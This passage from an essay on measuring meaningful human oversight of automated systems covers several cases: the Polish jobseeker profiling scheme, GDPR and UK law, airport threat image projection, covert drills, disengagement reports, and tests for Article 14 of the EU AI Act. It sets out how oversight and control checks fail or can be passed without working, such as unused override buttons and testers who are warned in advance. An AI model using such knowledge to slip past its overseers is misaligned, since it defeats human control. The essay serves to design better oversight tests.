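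The judgment focuses on what the outcome depends on rather than on the reviewer's powers. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. But a high rate of agreement between the score and the lender's decision is not enough to establish whether the lender draws strongly on the score. We would need to know what the lender would have done if the score had been different.

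Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The rules for law enforcement, which appear under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same definition. The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful.

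The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published for consultation in March, is meant to fill the gap. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises it as asking for reviewers to have real authority, understand the system's output and be able to override it. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is meaningfully involved in one decision but not in another within the same recruitment process. The manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers before offering her the job, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score.

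Regulators still find the test hard to apply. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), draws on guidelines, research, staff experience and the few court decisions that exist. Levitina's *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) argues that European law still does not sufficiently address the quality of oversight.

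### The Polish counsellors under these tests

The GDPR took effect only in 2018, near the end of the Polish scheme, and British law never applied to the scheme. The counsellors are still a good test case for the rules, because the ministry gave them real power to change the result and then discouraged them from using it.

The interviewers had the authority that the European guidance requires. They are much less likely to have assessed the data thoroughly, since a four-minute interview left little time for anything but filling in the form. They did influence the result through the answers they ticked, but supplying the data for a score is different from reviewing the score. If supplying data were enough, any automated decision would count as a human one whenever a clerk had typed in a date of birth.

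Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a stricter approach, under which decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The Polish software asked for reasons only when a counsellor disagreed, so more than 99 per cent of profiles had no written justification to show that anyone had assessed them. A counsellor who had thought hard about a case and agreed would have looked the same as one who had not read it. That is unfair to the careful counsellor, but the ministry designed the form and could have asked for a line of explanation either way.

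Under the SCHUFA test, too, the software seems to have made most of the decisions. The third profile ruled out most kinds of help, and counsellors nearly always left it in place. The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect because the score here did not come from a separate company. The low rate of changes also doesn't prove that counsellors would have accepted a different profile just as readily, but many probably would have, because interviews were short and counsellors feared their supervisors.

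Under the British approach, meaningful human involvement is assessed separately for each interview. A counsellor was meaningfully involved if she considered the profile and either changed it or had a reason for keeping it, but not if she clicked "accept" to get to the next person, even though she had the same power to change that profile. These laws require involvement that actually took place, so an unused power to intervene does not satisfy them, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires that the overseer be able to step in.

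The GDPR also gives organisations a reason to keep a human in the process who does very little. Article 22 does not apply to a decision with real human involvement, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether the involvement was real. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people cannot perform the oversight such policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it could rely on either.

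Britain has weakened the incentive in another way. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that since February 2026 the law has generally allowed solely automated decisions with safeguards, where it used to prohibit them with narrow exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, which would have mattered in Poland because the score took account of disability. An organisation can now more easily admit that nobody reviews its decisions, but it must then tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention.

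Those rights might have helped a Polish jobseeker more than the counsellor's review. Some of the unemployed people whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know which profile they had, or even that the profiling interview had given them one. But a right to contest the result would have helped only if the official who heard the complaint had more than four minutes and did not fear the green warning.

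## What evidence can show that an unused capacity exists

The low override rate in Poland did not measure how many wrong profiles the counsellors could have caught. Ruth and Martin have an override rate of zero, and a short calculation shows that their employers can learn little from it.

Suppose that Ruth catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and Martin catches none. If an operator watches N orders, a share r of them are dangerous, and the operator catches a share c of the dangerous ones, then

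P(no overrides) ≈ e^(−N × r × c)

Each pharmacist watches 10,000 orders a month. If one order in 1,000 is dangerous, Ruth should hold about nine a month on average, and the probability that she holds none is e^−9, or about 0.0001. If only one in 100,000 is dangerous, she should hold 0.09 a month on average, and the probability that she holds none is about 0.91. The probability that Martin holds none is 1 in both cases.

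Now suppose an inspector picks up a log that is equally likely to be Ruth's or Martin's and finds no held orders in it. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous, this finding lowers the probability that the log is Ruth's from 50 to 48 per cent. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, it lowers the probability to about one in 8,000. The absence of held orders is therefore, on its own, either nearly uninformative or evidence against the operator's capacity. A longer record without them can't show capacity either. Even at one dangerous order in 100,000, ten years would bring about twelve, and the probability that Ruth would hold none of them is about 0.00002.

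The calculation assumes that neither pharmacist holds a correct order. If Martin wrongly held one order in 5,000, he would average two holds a month, and only 14 per cent of his months would pass without one. At the lower error rate, a month without holds would then be more likely with Ruth than with Martin. The calculation also assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on who is checking, although doctors may prescribe more carefully when they expect it to be Ruth.

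Above all, it needs the error rate, which the log does not contain.

### Catches, false alarms and time

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sorts an airport screener's decisions into four outcomes, by whether the bag holds a threat and whether the screener stops it. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring AI as a signal detection problem. An employer needs two rates from these outcomes: the *hit rate*, which is the share of wrong decisions that the operator stops, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of correct decisions that she stops.

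Suppose ten of the 10,000 orders are dangerous, and a pharmacist holds nine of these and 20 harmless ones. Her hit rate is 90 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent. Her override rate of 0.29 per cent counts correct and mistaken holds together, so it would be the same if all 29 holds had been mistakes. Both rates are needed, since a pharmacist who held every order would have a perfect hit rate but would also hold every harmless order.

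The employer also has to measure the time from the order's appearance to the hold. If the cabinet opens after 60 seconds, a hold at 70 seconds is too late, even if the pharmacist's judgment was good. Average time can hide late holds, because a pharmacist who takes 20 seconds on nine orders and two minutes on the tenth averages 30 seconds but is still too late for one order in ten.

### Checking a sample afterwards

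A hospital can estimate the missing error rate by auditing orders already released. Suppose a second pharmacist checks a random 2,000 of the month's 10,000 released orders against the patients' records, without seeing the software's green tick. If she finds four dangerous orders, about 20 probably went out that month. An operator who catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders would miss 20 only if the software had produced about 200, and the operator would have held the other 180. If the log shows no holds, the operator is not catching 90 per cent.

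The sample has to be random. If the auditor looks only at orders that drew complaints, she will learn little about errors nobody noticed.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar records for companies that use AI in their own research. For randomly selected outputs, a company would record whether a human reviewed the output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had and how serious they were. It would also record whether each defect was found during the review, after it, or only once the output was in use. The timing separates defects that reviewers caught from those they missed. If a company only counted defects, a rise could mean that either the AI or the reviewers had got worse.

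Audits work best when errors are fairly common. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 2,000 orders would usually contain none, so the hospital has to create test errors deliberately.

### Planting threats in passengers' luggage

A *seeded error* is a known fault that testers place in the work stream to see whether the operator catches it. Airports do this on a large scale with *threat image projection*. As a screener examines X-ray images of luggage, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to 1 to 4 per cent of them. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

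Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of this at a European airport, with about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. *Reliability* here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects their ability instead of luck. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

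r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. By the formula, a reliability of 0.8 required about 1.7 times as many images, or 159 per screener. In the last half-year it required 324, and 82 per cent of the screeners had seen fewer than that.

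More images became necessary because average scores had risen above 90 per cent and the screeners had become hard to tell apart. The data cannot show whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of the images each year.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images had about 1.5 times the average screener's odds of finding the real item, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 85 per cent rather than 79. But the hit rate was lower in the covert tests than on the planted images, so the scores are better for ranking screeners than for predicting how many threats will get through.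 A screener who finds 90 per cent of the planted threats will probably find a smaller share of the real ones.

The test's difficulty mattered even more than the screener's score. The odds of finding an item in the most complex covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the airport's quality-control team rated the difficulty again after learning the result. Still, a hospital could give Ruth almost any hit rate by choosing overdoses that are easy or hard to spot.

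Neither the planted images nor the covert tests gave a false-alarm rate. The system counted how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics. A screener could therefore have improved her score just by pressing the button more often.

Planted threats can also look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 per cent had visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it had added it to a bag. The raters knew that every image contained a planted threat and could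 have the software outline it, so screeners at work may notice fewer of the flaws. But a screener who learns to look for badly placed guns will score well on planted threats and may miss a well-hidden gun.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the hospital plants 60 overdoses among Ruth's orders over a month and she catches them all. If her true miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.049. The hospital can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that she misses less than about 5 per cent of such overdoses. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure.

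Ruth would have to catch 300 planted overdoses in a row to bring the upper limit on her miss rate down to 1 per cent. If the hospital plants one a month, catching all 12 in a year would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22 per cent. If she misses one in 60, the limit rises from 5 per cent to nearly 8.

The same rule applies to audits. If the second pharmacist finds nothing wrong in 2,000 released orders, the true rate of dangerous orders could still be 1.5 in 1,000, or 15 a month.

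It takes far fewer tests to show that Martin misses overdoses than to show that Ruth reliably catches them. Martin would miss three planted overdoses out of three. An operator who catches 90 per cent would miss all three only once in 1,000 times, so a hospital that can't afford 60 tests should still run three.

The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones. Testing Ruth on weekday mornings with sixty tenfold overdoses of a blood thinner does not show whether she would notice a drug meant for another patient, or an overdose at the end of a night shift. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which is false if catching one overdose keeps her alert for the next.

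### Drills without warning

Testers can avoid some of these problems by bringing a real object or a staged emergency into an ordinary working day. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to an ABC News report summarised in Fortune (2015). One tester set off a metal detector, but the officers who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. After another round of tests in 2017, a source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80 per cent (Fortune, 2017).

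These figures are much worse than those from the European airport, where screeners found the item 79 per cent of the time, but the tests were different. The American testers tried to get past the whole checkpoint, including the scanners and pat-downs, whereas the European figure covers only the X-ray position. A red team tests how well the defence works against a clever opponent who knows it well, which is the right test for terrorism but not for estimating how many forgotten penknives get through. The American figures also reached the public through leaks, without the details needed to judge them.

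The value of a drill as evidence depends partly on who runs it. A manager who tests his own staff has an interest in their passing, and colleagues may warn each other. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2019 that in 2015 the Transportation Security Administration had found deficiencies in its own covert testing. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations argued that such tests should be independent of the organisation they examine.

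Drills can also measure how long people take to notice a problem. In 2001 Jeff Ellis & Associates, an American lifeguard-training company, ran more than 500 tests in which its staff put a mannequin under water at a working pool. The lifeguards took 74 seconds on average to notice it, and only 43 per cent noticed within 30 seconds. Yet nearly all of these lifeguards would have had clean records, since few swimmers ever need rescuing. The company sells training, so it had a reason to publicise poor results.

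Some emergencies are too dangerous to stage in flight, so airlines check pilots in simulators several times over a few years. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, such as a stall, both as they had practiced them in training and without warning. The pilots responded well and similarly to the familiar versions, but when the same events surprised them, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. A pilot can therefore pass every scheduled check and still respond badly to an unexpected emergency in flight, because he can prepare for the emergencies in the check.

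### How often to test the equipment

A person usually gets better with each test, but a switch only reveals whether it still works. If a standby device fails at a constant rate λ and its owner tests it at intervals of T, then

average unavailability ≈ λ × T / 2

On average, a fault appears halfway through the interval between tests and stays hidden until the next test. Suppose Ruth's button fails once in 50 years on average. With a test every year, it is out of order 1 per cent of the time. With a test every ten years, it is out of order about 10 per cent of the time, and the probability that it is out of order just before a test is about 18 per cent.

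The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repair follows immediately. Suppose yearly tests can find only half of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until the hospital replaces the button after ten years. The detectable faults then contribute about 0.5 per cent to the average unavailability and the hidden ones about 5 per cent, so the total is more than five times what the hospital believes. The weekly tests on the Deepwater Horizon could also find only some faults, because they never used the valve that the emergency system depended on.

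*Fault injection* tests equipment by deliberately causing the failure it is meant to handle. The video company Netflix has long run a program that randomly switches off its own servers during working hours, so that engineers discover what depends on them. In September 2014 its supplier, Amazon, had to restart many machines at short notice. *A State of Xen* (2014) reports that 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those did not come back, but customers noticed no interruption. A hospital could likewise crash its dispensing server while the cabinet is empty. This would reveal the broken link to Ruth's button in one afternoon, which ordinary button tests would miss however often they were repeated.

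### Multiplying the links

An override works only if several steps succeed in turn. Where an organisation has no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of cases that supervision covers, the share of failures it detects, and the share of those it corrects. Ruth's hospital might count four steps: she notices the overdose, judges it correctly, presses the button in time, and the cabinet locks. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the override works about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and fails in about one case in three.

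The multiplication is correct only if the links fail independently, which they don't when their failures share a cause. The chain would work 90 per cent of the time if all four links failed in the same tenth of emergencies, but only 60 per cent of the time if no two failed in the same emergency. Testing the links separately can't show where in that range the chain's reliability lies.

A greater danger is that the emergency itself weakens several links at once. The hospital measured each link's 0.9 reliability on ordinary days. During a network fault that also fills Ruth's screen with warnings and slows her button, each link might work only half the time, so all four would work together in only one emergency out of 16. Testing the links one at a time under ordinary conditions would not reveal this.

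When a shared cause can disable both a control and its backup, multiplying their failure rates always underestimates how often both fail. If two buttons each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if the second fails in one out of five cases where the first does, as the NRC assumed for the breakers at Salem, both fail once in 500 times.

### When the test is not the emergency

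If the true rate of dangerous orders is one in 100,000, planting 60 overdoses in a month would make them about 600 times as common as usual. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so Ruth would probably do better that month than in the quiet months the hospital wants to know about. The test would also give her practice, so the result would describe a pharmacist who had just caught 60 overdoses. If the hospital then stopped testing, the benefit of that practice would gradually fade.

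Airports keep planting threats for screeners to find, partly because this shows screeners more threats and gives them feedback. Since the tests can affect how screeners work, the sensible response is to make them permanent, so that screeners are tested under their normal working conditions. However, Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who sees only planted threats may relax once the system reports that a bag contains no planted threat.

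A finkish capacity is harder to test, because it may be present in every situation except a real emergency. Suppose the manager would persuade Ruth to release any alarming order. If the hospital tells him which orders are tests, he doesn't intervene in those, and she holds all 60. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 5 per cent on her miss rate in tests, but her miss rate in real cases is 100 per cent. The hospital can fix the test by not telling the manager which orders are tests, but only if it realizes that he might intervene.

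Tests are still useful, since every bridge and parachute depends on trials that fall short of the real event. But passed tests need support from an inspection of how the override works. A technician who follows the cable from Ruth's button to the server can see that a crash will cut it. Anyone who asks what happens when Ruth holds an order will hear about the manager. This kind of evidence concerns what Lewis called the causal basis of the disposition, and what could interfere with it. An inspector can still overlook something, and nobody can deliberately test or inspect for a fault that nobody has imagined.

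### California's disengagement reports

The best-known published figures on interventions come from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. It required companies testing self-driving cars to report each *disengagement*, when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers used the reports to rank the companies. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000.

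Baidu's lead may have been luck, because it rested on only six takeovers. The 95 per cent range for its true rate runs from about one every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000. The companies also drove on different roads and had some freedom to decide which takeovers were needed for safety. Waymo said in 2020 that takeover rates gave no relevant insight into what its cars could do.

Even a precise disengagement rate would combine how often the car makes errors, how often the driver catches them, and how often the driver intervenes unnecessarily. A safety driver who watches television instead of the road produces very few disengagements. If the public treats each disengagement as a fault, companies also have a reason to tell drivers to wait a little longer before taking the wheel, which defeats the purpose of having a safety driver.

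The reports are more useful when someone estimates what would have happened without the driver. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if drivers had not taken over. Over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, they counted 18 real contacts with other road users or objects and 29 that happened only in simulation. Those 29 are evidence that drivers stepped in when it mattered. The drivers' success rate can't be calculated as 29 out of 47, because several of the real contacts were other vehicles running into the Waymo car, which no safety driver could have prevented. The simulations were also Waymo's own and relied on assumptions about how other people on the road would have reacted.

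### Testing human oversight of AI

AI regulators will soon have to decide which of these kinds of evidence to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to check whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or the company could run studies in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

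Martin's hospital could pass the checklist, because he has a button and an hour's course would supply the training and the warning. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against this mistake of treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". They add that a single success does not establish a reliable rate, which is the same point the rule of three makes with numbers.

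The studies would expose Martin, but they are expensive because they need people trained in experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment if the checklist leaves doubt. But Martin may pass the checklist without raising any doubt, so no experiment would follow. It would be safer to test every overseer of a high-risk system with a few seeded errors, which is cheap and catches the worst cases, and to keep the long experiments for systems where people can die even if overseers miss only a small share of errors.

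Errors are hard to seed in tasks where people disagree about what counts as an error. A tenfold overdose is plainly wrong, but Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. If software ranks job applicants, testers can plant a candidate whose qualifications the software has misread, but they can't as easily plant an unfair ranking and count who spots it.

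The right test also depends on the overseer's purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In *handover*, the human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, so testers need timed surprise drills. For *error detection*, they need to plant errors and see whether the human catches them. In *synergy*, the human and the system together do better than either alone, so testers have to compare the pair with each working alone and count the correct system decisions that the human wrongly overrode. A pharmacist could pass the error detection test but fail the synergy test if she held so many harmless orders that the delays harmed patients more than the software's mistakes.

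Practice still lags behind these proposals. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's duties to methods of checking them, and one item is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. This is the right question, but whoever designs the assessment must work out most of how to answer it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Manheim and Homewood call the metrics for meaningful oversight even more rudimentary than those for AI models.

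Nobody has settled how long a test result should remain valid. Langer and colleagues ask whether a company should test again after each software update or change of staff. Both seem necessary in Ruth's case, since an update may bring new kinds of error and a new pharmacist has her own hit rate. Manheim and Homewood also consider changes in use, with the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on an adult passenger who can take over in heavy rain. Even if the car passed every test with that passenger, the results no longer apply once a parent uses it to send the children to school alone.
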